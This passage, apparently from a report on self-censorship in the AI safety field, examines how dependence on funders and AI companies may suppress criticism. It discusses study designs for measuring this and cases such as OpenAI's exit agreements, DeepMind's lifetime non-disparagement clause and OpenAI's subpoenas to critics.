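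Without medicine and misinformation, the totals are about 3.5% for companies and 3.2% for universities. Universities often have hospitals and medical schools, which could explain the gap in medicine even if companies aren't reluctant to study it. Companies also studied accuracy relatively more than universities did. False statements are an embarrassing flaw in their products, but companies have a commercial reason to fix them because customers complain. The figures therefore suggest that companies study what matters to their business, which isn't the same as avoiding bad news.

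### Who controls the evidence

Companies can influence research without paying outsiders. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies have an advantage drug and tobacco companies lacked, because their products collect the data needed to study any harm they cause. Technology companies' own scientists usually sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish, and each company decides which outsiders may see its data.

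A company can also set a lower standard of proof for good news. Meta's researchers accepted a 10% chance of a false positive in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. In Meta's research with academics on the 2020 US election, people who left Facebook voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. The probability of such a result arising by chance was 1.5%, or 7.6% after correcting for the number of tests, and the team reported no significant effect. The result would have counted as an effect under the standard Meta had used for well-being. The second study was probably the better one, because correcting for many tests is good practice, but the difference in standards is still a problem.

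These examples come from an article whose authors chose them to argue for stronger safeguards. They show that companies can shape the evidence, but not how often they do.

The argument applies strongly to AI. According to Strauss and colleagues, only developers can see users' conversations, internal incident reports, the data used to adjust a model and the results of many internal tests. When academics get access, they often need the company's approval to publish.

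Unequal access to data can hide self-censorship from anyone who compares publications. Suppose 40 of 100 independent researchers suspect a flaw in a company's model, but none can get the data to check. They have no criticism they think worth stating, so they publish nothing. Ten evaluators with early access confirm the flaw, and five of them (50%) keep quiet because they fear losing that access. The other five publish, so an analyst who counted papers would find more criticism from the evaluators than from the independent group, and might conclude that dependence makes researchers more willing to criticize.

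### Linking authors to their funders

A study of AI safety would first need a list of researchers and their writing. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) offers a starting point, with papers collected from 35 AI safety labs and a number of individuals. The labs include Anthropic, Redwood Research, METR, several university centres and the UK government's AI Security Institute. But a researcher who thinks a funder's strategy is wrong is more likely to write a blog post about it than a conference paper, so the study would also need posts, newsletters and podcast transcripts.

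The analyst would then record which funders each person depended on and when. Public grant lists cover much of the philanthropic money, and acknowledgements, CVs and tax filings could fill some gaps. The record should also include shares in AI companies, non-monetary support, and grants that reach a researcher through another organisation. Dates matter because someone whose grant ended last month may still hope for another. The analyst could reasonably count people as dependent from their first application until a year after their last payment, then check whether a different cut-off changes the result.

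Finding independent researchers to compare with grantees would be harder. University professors with no AI safety grants differ from grantees in much more than funding. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), some experts doubted the neutrality of company research, while one suspected that AI safety researchers were prejudiced against work from traditional academia. A professor outside the AI safety community who never criticises Coefficient Giving may have barely heard of it. It would be better to compare grantees with safety researchers who have a different main funder, or to compare the same people at different times.

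### Coding the criticism

Next, readers called coders would decide whether each text criticises a named organisation and record how serious each criticism is. They need written rules with examples. "Anthropic weakened its safety policy under commercial pressure" would count, but "AI labs should be more careful" would not, because it doesn't name an organisation. Before the coders start, an assistant should remove the authors' names and affiliations, because a coder who knows that the funder pays the author may read a mild remark differently.

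Two coders should read the same sample independently to show how far the result depends on judgement. Suppose they read 200 texts. They agree that 20 are critical and 160 are not, and they disagree about the other 20, with each coder calling ten of those critical. They agree on 90% of texts, which sounds excellent. But each coder called 15% of the texts critical, so they would have agreed on 74.5% by chance (0.15² + 0.85²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

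κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers would consider 0.61 usable but not good, and would rewrite the rules before going further.

Language models can read far more than people can, but when critical texts are rare, they too can flag more texts wrongly than correctly. Suppose 200 of 10,000 texts are critical, and a model finds 180 of them but wrongly flags just 3% of the rest, which is 294 texts. Then 62% of the 474 flagged texts are mistakes, so people should read all 474 before counting anything. Different models can also give different answers. Strauss and colleagues used two models to estimate how much research on testing dealt with products in actual use, and the estimates ranged from about 15% to 35%.

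Once the codes are reliable, the analyst can compare how often researchers criticise their own funder with how often they criticise someone else's. The table gives invented results for two funders, in serious criticisms per 100 researchers per year.

| | Criticisms of funder A | Criticisms of funder B |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers funded by A | 4 | 12 |
| Researchers funded by B | 10 | 6 |

The first column alone might mean that A's grantees are timid. But they criticise B twice as often as B's own grantees do, so timidity can't be the whole explanation. Suppose each rate depends on how outspoken the group is, how much the target deserves criticism, and a factor θ that applies only to one's own funder. Outspokenness and merit then cancel out:

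θ² = (4 × 6) / (12 × 10) = 0.2, so θ = 0.45.

Researchers criticise their own funder 45% as often as one would otherwise expect. An analyst could measure this for companies too, for example by comparing how often evaluators with early access to Anthropic's models criticise Anthropic with how often they criticise OpenAI.

Fear is still only one explanation for the missing 55%, because agreement and selection would also lower θ.

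### Before and after a grant ends

Following the same people over time removes much of this problem, because a researcher's basic outlook rarely changes when a grant ends. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a version of this design for language research, comparing authors' work before and after they join a company. For studying self-censorship, it is more useful to compare researchers' work before and after they stop depending on a funder.

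Simply comparing their writing before and after would be misleading if the whole field became more critical in the meantime. A difference-in-differences design subtracts the change among similar people who never depended on the funder. Suppose an analyst counts critical posts per 100 person-months, where one person-month is one researcher followed for one month:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
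| Former recipients | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Others | 4 | 5 | +1 |

The effect is (5 − 2) − (5 − 4) = 2 extra critical posts per 100 person-months. If fear explains all of it, the recipients were withholding half of their critical posts before the change, writing two per 100 person-months instead of four. This share resembles the withheld-criticism rate but counts posts instead of people.

The calculation assumes that the two groups' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The analyst can't observe this, but can check whether the rates moved in parallel in earlier years. The result also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number or the same percentage. The others' rate rose by 25%. If the recipients' rate would also have risen by 25%, it would have reached 2.5, and the effect would be 2.5 instead of 2.

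The small number of posts makes this effect hard to detect. With 50 people in each group, followed for a year before and a year after, the four rates would be based on only 12, 30, 24 and 30 posts. The effect of 2 would have a margin of error of about 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. A study would need roughly 260 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and more if a few prolific critics wrote most of the posts.

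The reason the grant ended also matters. A funder may have dropped researchers because they had started to criticise it, or researchers may have left because they had lost faith in its strategy. In both cases, their criticism would rise for reasons other than reduced fear. People who lose their income may also be angry. The analyst can check for this by counting their criticism of a comparison organisation. If that also rose by one post more than it did among the others, only half of the effect of 2 would be specific to the funder. This check would miss anger directed only at the funder, so the analyst should also read what people wrote. A post about a problem the author already knew about three years earlier is better evidence of withheld criticism than a complaint about losing the grant.

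The best test would be an event that ended many researchers' dependence at once, for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

### When leading scientists die

Economists have used the early deaths of famous scientists as such events. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compares 3,076 small fields in which these scientists had worked, identified by software that groups articles by content, with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive.

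After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% less in the field than expected. Everyone else published 8.6% more, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The two groups of fields had followed similar paths before the deaths. The increase also appeared after sudden deaths, which nobody could have prepared for.

The explanation resembles self-censorship. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure, and the effect was concentrated in fields that had lost an especially accomplished one. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out, though fewer newcomers arrived where a star's close colleagues still held such influence.

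Entering a field differs from criticising someone, and some outsiders may have thought that a field with a star in it had few discoveries left to make. The study is still relevant to AI safety because the change came from people who had never worked with the star. If a dominant funder left, the new critics might likewise be people who had avoided the field rather than the funder's former grantees, and an analyst who followed only the grantees would miss them.

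The study also shows that a precise estimate requires many events. Even with 452 deaths, the plausible range for the 8.6% increase is about 2.5% to 15%. The deaths were spread over 29 years, so whatever else happened in a particular year largely averaged out. AI safety has had only a few comparable events.

### Three events in AI safety

FTX collapsed suddenly in November 2022, for reasons unrelated to what its grantees thought. But testing whether they criticised FTX more afterwards would be pointless, because the collapse gave everyone something new to criticise at the same time as it ended FTX's power to refuse to renew grants.

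A better test would look at what FTX's grantees wrote about Coefficient Giving. They became more dependent on it when FTX collapsed in November 2022, because they lost their main alternative. If fear of losing funding matters, they should have criticised it less after that, compared with researchers who had never taken FTX money. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which changed what the whole field was writing about. FTX's fund had also existed for less than a year, so the period before the collapse is short.

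A comparison of published posts would also miss criticism that went unpublished in both periods. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, abrahamrowe (2026) recalls drafting a post, about six months before FTX collapsed, with concerns about a congressional campaign that FTX's founder supported, and regretting not having posted such worries at the time. A count of posts would not show whether fear, doubt or lack of time kept such criticism unpublished.

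A second event came in 2024, when Good Ventures decided to stop funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. Because it dropped whole areas, an individual grantee's past criticism is less likely to have caused the loss than when a funder rejects a single application. However, Good Ventures did not publish a full list of the areas, and much of the affected work seems to have concerned animals rather than AI. It also remained the field's dominant funder, so an organisation that lost one grant might still have another or hope to get one later. That hope was reasonable, because in 2025 Good Ventures became willing again to fund work on whether AI systems could have moral status, which it had previously declined to support.

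This event could produce interesting examples, but probably not a convincing estimate of self-censorship. Former grantees who became more critical may have been angry about losing the money, while those who did not may still have been afraid.

The third event is the release of Anthropic employees' shares, expected in spring 2027. Researchers therefore have time to write down their predictions and coding rules before the money arrives, which they can't do for either of the earlier events.

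After the release, employees who sell their shares will have less to lose if a criticism hurts the company, so they may speak more freely, especially once they leave. Nonprofits that receive donations from employees will have more funding at risk. If fear of losing funding affects what they publish, they should start to criticise Anthropic less, relative to how often they criticise OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This drop in criticism is more likely because Anthropic will match employees' gifts by up to three to one, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). A nonprofit that received $1 million from an employee could then get another $3 million from Anthropic.

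Spring 2027 is not a clean starting point, though. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a February 2026 offer that let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Anthropic's filing also gives several release dates for restricted shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Nonprofits may already be censoring themselves because the money is widely expected. The "before" period should therefore end no later than January 2026, and preferably earlier.

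The amount of money is uncertain too. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed that Friday at $88.30. A planned gift of 100,000 shares would have fallen in value from $11.2 million to $8.8 million within days. An analyst should record what each nonprofit actually received, and when, instead of treating everyone as dependent from a single date. The analyst could then compare nonprofits that received money early with similar ones that received it later.

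### Predictions about which groups will grow

In early 2026, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum made three predictions for the next five years. The writer worried that Anthropic's wealth would come to fund the organisations meant to monitor the company, and that this would weaken them even if all the donors were sincere.

The first prediction is that money derived from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits. If other funders kept giving the roughly $1.8 billion forecast for 2026, reaching 40% would require about $1.2 billion a year from those shares, or about 1% of the co-founders' pledge. That could easily happen, but it would show only how much the nonprofits depend on this money, not what effects that dependence has.

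The second prediction is that groups recommending binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the field as a whole. This would be a sign of selection, since the groups could speak as freely as ever but have less money to publicize their views. They might also grow slowly because other donors disagree with them or they are badly run. To test the prediction fairly, someone would have to list the groups now, before knowing which will grow.

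The third prediction is that METR will grow more slowly than evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry. The writer admitted that METR could do well or badly for reasons specific to it. "Aligned with Anthropic" also needs to be defined in advance, or people could choose the comparison groups afterwards to suit the result.

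The writer also said it would count against the worry if sources outside the industry provided more than half of the funding and if safety groups produced findings that led to binding limits on Anthropic. The second condition is too strict, because governments could ignore good and fearless research.

None of the three predictions is about what researchers write. A more direct test of self-censorship would be the prediction that groups that accept Anthropic money will criticise Anthropic less often, relative to OpenAI, than they did in 2025, while similar groups that refuse the money will show no such drop.

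## Testimony, contracts and incidents in AI safety

Until somebody compares what dependent and independent AI safety researchers publish, the public evidence of self-censorship in the field consists mainly of contracts, incidents and testimony. A contract that forbids criticism shows that a company wanted the power to punish critics, but not that anyone kept quiet because of it. A researcher's account of shelving an article is good evidence of one case, if it is honest. A researcher who says that colleagues are afraid may have talked to 30 of them or to two, and may have mistaken politeness for fear.

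By this standard, the evidence about AI companies is much stronger than the evidence about philanthropic funders. This doesn't mean that companies cause more silence, because an employer has to put a ban on criticism in writing if it wants a court to enforce it, whereas a funder can decline to renew a grant, which leaves no document for a journalist to find.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in how OpenAI would handle advanced AI, refused, putting at risk about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

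Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless it had made the same promise to them.

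Altman's statement that OpenAI had never used the power is weak reassurance, because a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out. The secrecy also meant that outsiders could conclude nothing from the lack of complaints before May 2024. But nobody knows how many signers had a criticism to make, so we can't use the contract to calculate a rate of withheld criticism.

The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the dangers of AI. The letter asked companies to let former staff raise concerns in public, according to *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction* (Robson, 2024). Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI. All four current employees signed anonymously, compared with two of the seven former employees. If both groups had been equally willing to give their names, there would have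 been about a 5% chance that all four current employees would be among the six anonymous signatories. The signatories were probably bolder than their colleagues, since they were willing to sign a critical letter at all.

Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024, one of its co-founders said that the company had stopped using them and would not enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns. He also described some of the earlier wording as ambiguous. A critic of Anthropic called this a lie in a forum post, citing former employees who said that the ban was explicit and that the company had rejected at least one attempt to resist it.

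### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The most recent dispute is at Google DeepMind. The Washington Post examined a contract and interviewed two employees, and reported that the contract barred staff in Britain from publicly criticising the company for the rest of their lives (summarised in Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, 2026). Many people had signed the clause as a condition of getting the job, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about it, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

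A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson's reply that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that new hires no longer face the restriction after they leave, but that existing contracts have not changed. Employees want Google to amend those too. Their caution is reasonable, because a later executive could reverse a statement to staff more easily than a signed amendment.

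| Company | Who made the promise | What a critic risked | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Departing staff | Shares they had already earned | Released most former staff and said it would not take their shares |
| Anthropic | Some staff who received severance pay | Probably a legal claim | Stopped using the terms and said it would not enforce them over safety concerns |
| Google DeepMind | Staff in Britain, often when hired | A lawsuit, or dismissal if still employed | Freed new hires after they leave and said it would not pursue former staff |

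One anonymous DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, it must be meant to intimidate people. Google's lawyers may instead have copied a standard clause without thinking much about researchers. Either way, the clause could have the same effect on a nervous employee. British law protects people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, even after they leave a job, but Radar Digital notes that the law does not cover every public criticism. A researcher who thought DeepMind's tests were poor would probably need a lawyer to find out whether they were protected.

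These reports show that the clause exists and that some staff object to it, but not how many people it binds. None of the employees identified a specific warning they had withheld. If the clause were removed, confidentiality rules would still apply. A former employee could then call the company careless but might be unable to publish the test results that showed it.

### The engineer who broke the clause

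Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 and criticised Google's military work. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), which draws on her first-hand account, reports that she asked to discuss Google's cloud contract with Israel at a team meeting and that a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She said that the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language.

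If her account is accurate, this was suppression, since her employer stopped her from raising a subject and removed what she posted. It might still have been ordinary moderation of a workplace channel if the company also deleted strong language about other subjects. Journalists saw the letter she sent to her colleagues, but the reports do not independently confirm the deletions.

Liguori had expected that Google might fire her, but a lawsuit frightened her more. She spoke anyway, and about two weeks later the executive announced that Google would not enforce the clause against departing employees. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she distinguished between where people think the boundaries are and where they really are. Her case supports that distinction, though Google may have been unwilling to sue someone whose resignation was already in the news, and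 a less prominent critic could not count on the same treatment.

Her case is also only loosely related to AI safety research. Liguori worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, and Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that she left over military contracts rather than fear of an AI apocalypse. Evidence about safety is thinner. Ette Media reproduces a post in which Andreas Kirsch wrote that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts. This is a second-hand report of fear, with no indication of how many staff he meant.

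More than 600 Google staff signed a petition to the chief executive against a partnership with the Pentagon while still employed there. A petition with hundreds of names protects each person who signs it, so it doesn't show that any of them would have felt safe publishing an article alone.

### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025, during a legal fight with Elon Musk over its conversion to a more conventional company, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home at dinner time, and that OpenAI was demanding his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

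Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was involved. Encode denied taking money from Musk. Kwon's explanation could justify questions about Musk, since companies often use subpoenas to look for links between an opponent and his supporters. It is less obvious why OpenAI needed a lobbyist's messages to legislators about a safety bill.

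OpenAI's subpoenas are documented acts that burdened its critics, whatever the company intended, but they don't count as suppression in the sense used here because OpenAI neither funded nor employed these groups. A small nonprofit that sees another group hiring lawyers may direct its criticism at someone other than OpenAI. Calvin, however, responded by criticising OpenAI more publicly than before.

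The episode also drew a rare public remark from someone whose job depended on the company. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. His post is first-hand evidence that a senior employee thought he might be penalized for mild criticism and voiced it anyway.

### Talking about extinction

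In 2026, a former Google DeepMind spokesperson described limits on discussing the risk of human extinction. A spokesperson would know the rules for press statements well, but perhaps not how strictly the company applied them to researchers.

DeepMind has not avoided the subject altogether. Fortune (2025) describes a 145-page DeepMind paper, co-authored by co-founder Shane Legg, that discusses severe harm from AI as capable as people but does not specify how such AI might cause extinction. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, according to Fortune (2026). Neither example contradicts the former spokesperson, because a company can publish approved statements on a subject and still restrict what other employees say about it.

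Leaders at other companies also discuss existential risk. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026)). Anthropic warned investors of existential risks in its prospectus.

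These warnings by company staff apply equally to every developer. An analyst who counted them as criticism could find hundreds of frank statements and still miss a widespread reluctance among staff to write "Our last safety test was inadequate".

People may also soften their warnings for reasons other than fear. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that others in the field use milder language about extinction largely because of what they can say in polite company. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI policy grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, replied that his own inside view since 2010 was that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He said he became less sure when he gave weight to other people's opinions, and he attributed his difference with Yudkowsky more to how confident people can reasonably be than to social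 pressure. Someone in his position could honestly publish the milder view, and a reader who knew only the stronger one might wrongly suspect self-censorship.

### Colleagues who feared for their grants

The best-known testimony about philanthropic funders came in 2021 from Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, at a similar centre in Cambridge. They had written a paper criticising what they called the techno-utopian approach to studying human extinction. In a forum post, they said that some colleagues had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders who shared that outlook. They also said that senior scholars had told them privately that they could lose grants from sources such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised central figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Cremer and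 Kemp said they did not know whether these concerns were warranted.

The two heard their colleagues' fears first-hand, but they had no direct evidence of how funders treated critics. They also kept the colleagues' names private, so nobody else could ask them what the fears were based on.

A commenter who disclosed that they were about to start work at Open Philanthropy argued that the fears were unfounded. Open Philanthropy had repeatedly funded Cremer's institute, which employed dozens of researchers, and the commenter found it inconceivable that one paper would end that support. Kemp's centre did not appear in the funder's grants database, so it had no grant to lose. The commenter had looked for a documented case of retaliation for years and found none.

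This is useful evidence from someone who had heard many private conversations among the movement's leaders. But the argument about the database covers only existing grants, and Kemp's centre could still have hoped for a future one. A funder could also penalise a critic without discussing it in front of anyone likely to object.

One of the paper's authors largely agreed with the commenter about Open Philanthropy. The author had asked the senior scholars for their evidence and found it unconvincing, and personal experience with the funder's staff suggested the opposite. But the author worried that some of these scholars influenced junior researchers' funding and jobs, and acted on their fear whether or not it was justified.

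If so, the funder could have done nothing wrong while employers and senior colleagues discouraged criticism on its behalf. A survey would need questions about them as well as the funder to record this attempted suppression, and even then it would be unclear whether the funder had done anything to cause it.

Another commenter suggested a different explanation through an invented story about a charity. The director thinks a new researcher's critical paper is poor and unoriginal, but to avoid making an enemy, she warns instead that it could endanger the charity's funding. The commenter offered no evidence that anything similar had happened to Cremer and Kemp, and another reader objected strongly to the insinuation. Still, someone who dislikes a paper could use the funders' disapproval as a convenient excuse, and second-hand reports of fear can't rule this out.

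The paper was published, so its authors did not withhold their criticism. They wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute. These penalties came from colleagues rather than a funder, so a survey that covered only money, work and access would miss them.

### How fear spreads by report

In early 2023, a member of the team behind the forum LessWrong wrote that they had repeatedly heard people were reluctant to voice criticism. Apart from personal disputes, most of the fears involved things like annoying an important funder by criticising its ideas or questioning its honesty. The writer had recently moved to Berkeley, where many people in the field live, and said the post was based on personal experience, not a rigorous survey. The people who confided in the writer may have been unusually worried, or several may have repeated the same story.

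The writer thought that people overestimated both the likelihood and the severity of a penalty, and that they should speak up even if the worst happened. The writer also explained that this advice was easier for a former software engineer to follow than for others, because they could return to a well-paid industry job after offending every funder in the field. A junior researcher without that option might be equally brave and still have more reason to keep quiet.

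A reader replied that they had once thought such fears irrational. They said they then applied for a job at an organisation devoted to the long-term future, which rejected them immediately because they did not accept its philosophy. They had set out this disagreement in an essay that later appeared in a handbook for newcomers to effective altruism.

The rejection is closer to selection than to punishment for speaking, since the organisation might have rejected the applicant even if they had given the same opinions only in an interview. Other people who wanted to work there would still have a reason to hide their disagreements.

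Critics also learn very little from individual rejections about whether a funder penalizes criticism. If a funder rejects 70% of all applicants and treats critics like everyone else, it will still reject about seven in ten critics. Each of them could sincerely blame an old critical blog post, and their stories might convince other people to keep quiet.

### What Open Philanthropy said about critics

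Late in 2024, while responding to what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's AI grants, Muehlhauser said that it was happy to work with people who were highly critical of it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that this seemed true of Open Philanthropy's staff. His best guess was that it was much less true of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. He thought that public criticism of Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz could strongly affect whether a recommended grant went through.

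Habryka had relevant experience, because his organisation had lost Good Ventures' support when the funder withdrew from several areas that year. The loss may also have left him with a grievance. His claim was about what Good Ventures might do, and he did not identify a grant it had refused because of criticism.

The two also disagreed about Good Ventures' share of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Habryka put it at about 95%, which Muehlhauser said was untrue, especially for his own team. Habryka then gave the example of a project that would bring in about $20 million a year from other donors, and credited Open Philanthropy with half of that. When added to roughly $600 million from Good Ventures, this $10 million was less than 2% of the total.

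Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025. If Good Ventures still gave about $600 million, its share of the total would be about 75%, or 86% if Coefficient gets credit for only half of the other donors' gifts. Habryka's figure of 95% would now be too high, but most of the money would still depend on Good Ventures, which he thought was less tolerant of critics.

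Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures was unwilling to fund some right-of-centre policy work. He said Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Habryka doubted this and thought the limit discouraged people from starting such projects. If people don't propose projects for this reason, that is a selection effect. It would count as self-censorship only if people kept quiet about a criticism to remain eligible.

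Muehlhauser later posted examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising the leading AI companies, because some people doubted how often this happened. He called the list a convenience sample, meaning that a colleague had gathered examples that were easy to find. Habryka questioned some of the names, and Muehlhauser admitted that two Vox journalists were on the list by mistake, because Open Philanthropy had not funded their section. One of them was Piper, who had exposed OpenAI's exit agreements.

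The remaining examples show that taking the funder's money did not stop some people from criticising AI companies. They don't show how many others held back, because the list covered only people who had spoken. Muehlhauser offered only his assurance that grantees feel free to criticise the philanthropy itself, and Habryka offered only his doubts.

### Open attacks on Anthropic

Researchers openly attacked Anthropic around its share offering in November 2026, which is the best evidence against a general climate of silence. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Adler added that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside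 Anthropic's headquarters, and Jacob Coxon, who had quit the company in September over safety, spoke to them.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had sought to show that developers could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to a vision of putting safety first.

Long posts criticizing Anthropic also find readers on the field's own forums. The writer who disputed the co-founder's account of the severance terms also accused the company's leaders of breaking a promise not to advance the most powerful AI, weakening their safety policy and lobbying against strong regulation. According to the post, Moskovitz and a former FTX executive had believed Anthropic would not release models ahead of its competitors. Some employees remembered a general strategy instead of a commitment. Readers can check some of these accusations against public documents, but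 others depend on private conversations.

The post describes a criticism that someone nearly made. At a social event, a person from outside Anthropic asked several of its employees about the supposed promise. They agreed it was odd that an investor had understood it as a firm policy, and the conversation moved on. The person later regretted letting the matter drop. Nothing in the account suggests fear of losing a grant or a job. Pressing the point would have been awkward, and that can be enough to keep people quiet even without a threat.

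Open critics sometimes also reveal that others are less open. Adler described, under his own name, "many researchers" who did not give theirs. They may have feared a penalty or simply had no reason to talk to a journalist. Nolan's account of strains on Anthropic's safety culture likewise draws partly on three former employees and two other people who are not named there.

### Who speaks, and what it costs them

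The prominent critics differ in how much they depended on the organisations they criticised.

| Critic | Target | Position when speaking | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Had left, with shares at risk | Risked about $1.7 million but kept it |
| Joshua Achiam | OpenAI | Senior employee | Feared for his career; no penalty reported at the time |
| Nathan Calvin | OpenAI | Worked for an independent nonprofit | Received a subpoena |
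| Sofia Liguori | Google | Had resigned, under a lifetime clause | Gave up her job and risked a lawsuit |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Had resigned | Gave up his job |
| Steven Adler | Anthropic | Had worked for a rival and co-founded a standards group | None reported |
| Cremer and Kemp | Influential thinkers and funders | One author's institute had Open Philanthropy grants | Lost friends, collaborators and mentors |
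| Oliver Habryka | Good Ventures | Had already lost its funding | None reported after he spoke |

Most of them had left, had already lost the money or had never received it. Achiam is the clearest exception among the companies' critics, and his criticism was also the mildest. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports a case that fits the more common pattern. Two DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, publicly warned about the pace and safety of AI development in September 2026 and resigned from the company. *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (CNA, 2026) reports that a former DeepMind employee's warning came shortly after Coxon's, so one resignation may have made the next easier.

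This pattern would appear if employees feared a penalty for speaking out. It would also appear if people quit because they had become critical, since anyone who thinks their employer is endangering the world has a good reason to leave, even if leaving doesn't make them freer to say so. Journalists may also pay more attention to critics who have quit, because a resignation makes a warning more newsworthy.

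The losses people suffered from speaking out are also hard to interpret, because those who expected the worst penalties may never have spoken. Giving up a job is a loss, but usually not one that the employer imposed, and a well-known researcher can often find another job.

A lot of criticism from independent researchers can also hide silence among dependent ones. Suppose 300 researchers hold a serious criticism of Anthropic, and 100 of them depend on it for access, income or expected donations. If 60 of the independent researchers and two of the dependent ones publish their criticism, readers will see 62 public critics and may conclude that everyone feels free to speak, even if 40 of the dependent researchers are keeping quiet from fear. The withheld-criticism rate among dependent researchers would then be 40%.

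### The missing survey

No one appears to have published a survey of a known list of AI safety researchers about whether they have withheld criticism of a funder or an AI company for fear of a penalty. The survey in which 82% of AI workers reported staying silent covered a different, poorly defined group. In its 2023 poll of senior people in the field, Open Philanthropy asked whether they supported a planned programme, not whether they felt free to oppose it. AIWI's survey of staff at six companies comes closest, but it leaves out grantees of philanthropies, and the number of people invited is unknown.

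It is hard to judge from the testimony about funders how common self-censorship is, because Cremer and Kemp did not report how many colleagues they had consulted, and the LessWrong writer did not count the people who had confided in them. The number of people these writers had spoken to, and the number of those who had dropped a specific criticism, would have been more informative than a general report of fear. The equivalent for DeepMind's clause would be how many people it binds and how many of them had decided against a particular publication because of it.

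## Planning a study of the AI safety field

A team measuring how much criticism AI safety researchers withhold would need to survey them, collect anonymous comments and compare publications, because each method can fail in a different way. To get a first measurement before Anthropic shareholders' donations begin to reach nonprofits, the team should finish its survey by about the end of March 2027. Those donations could begin by mid-May. Most shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the November 2026 offering before they can sell, according to Canelakes, and the wait could end sooner, after the company's first-quarter results.

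### Building the list

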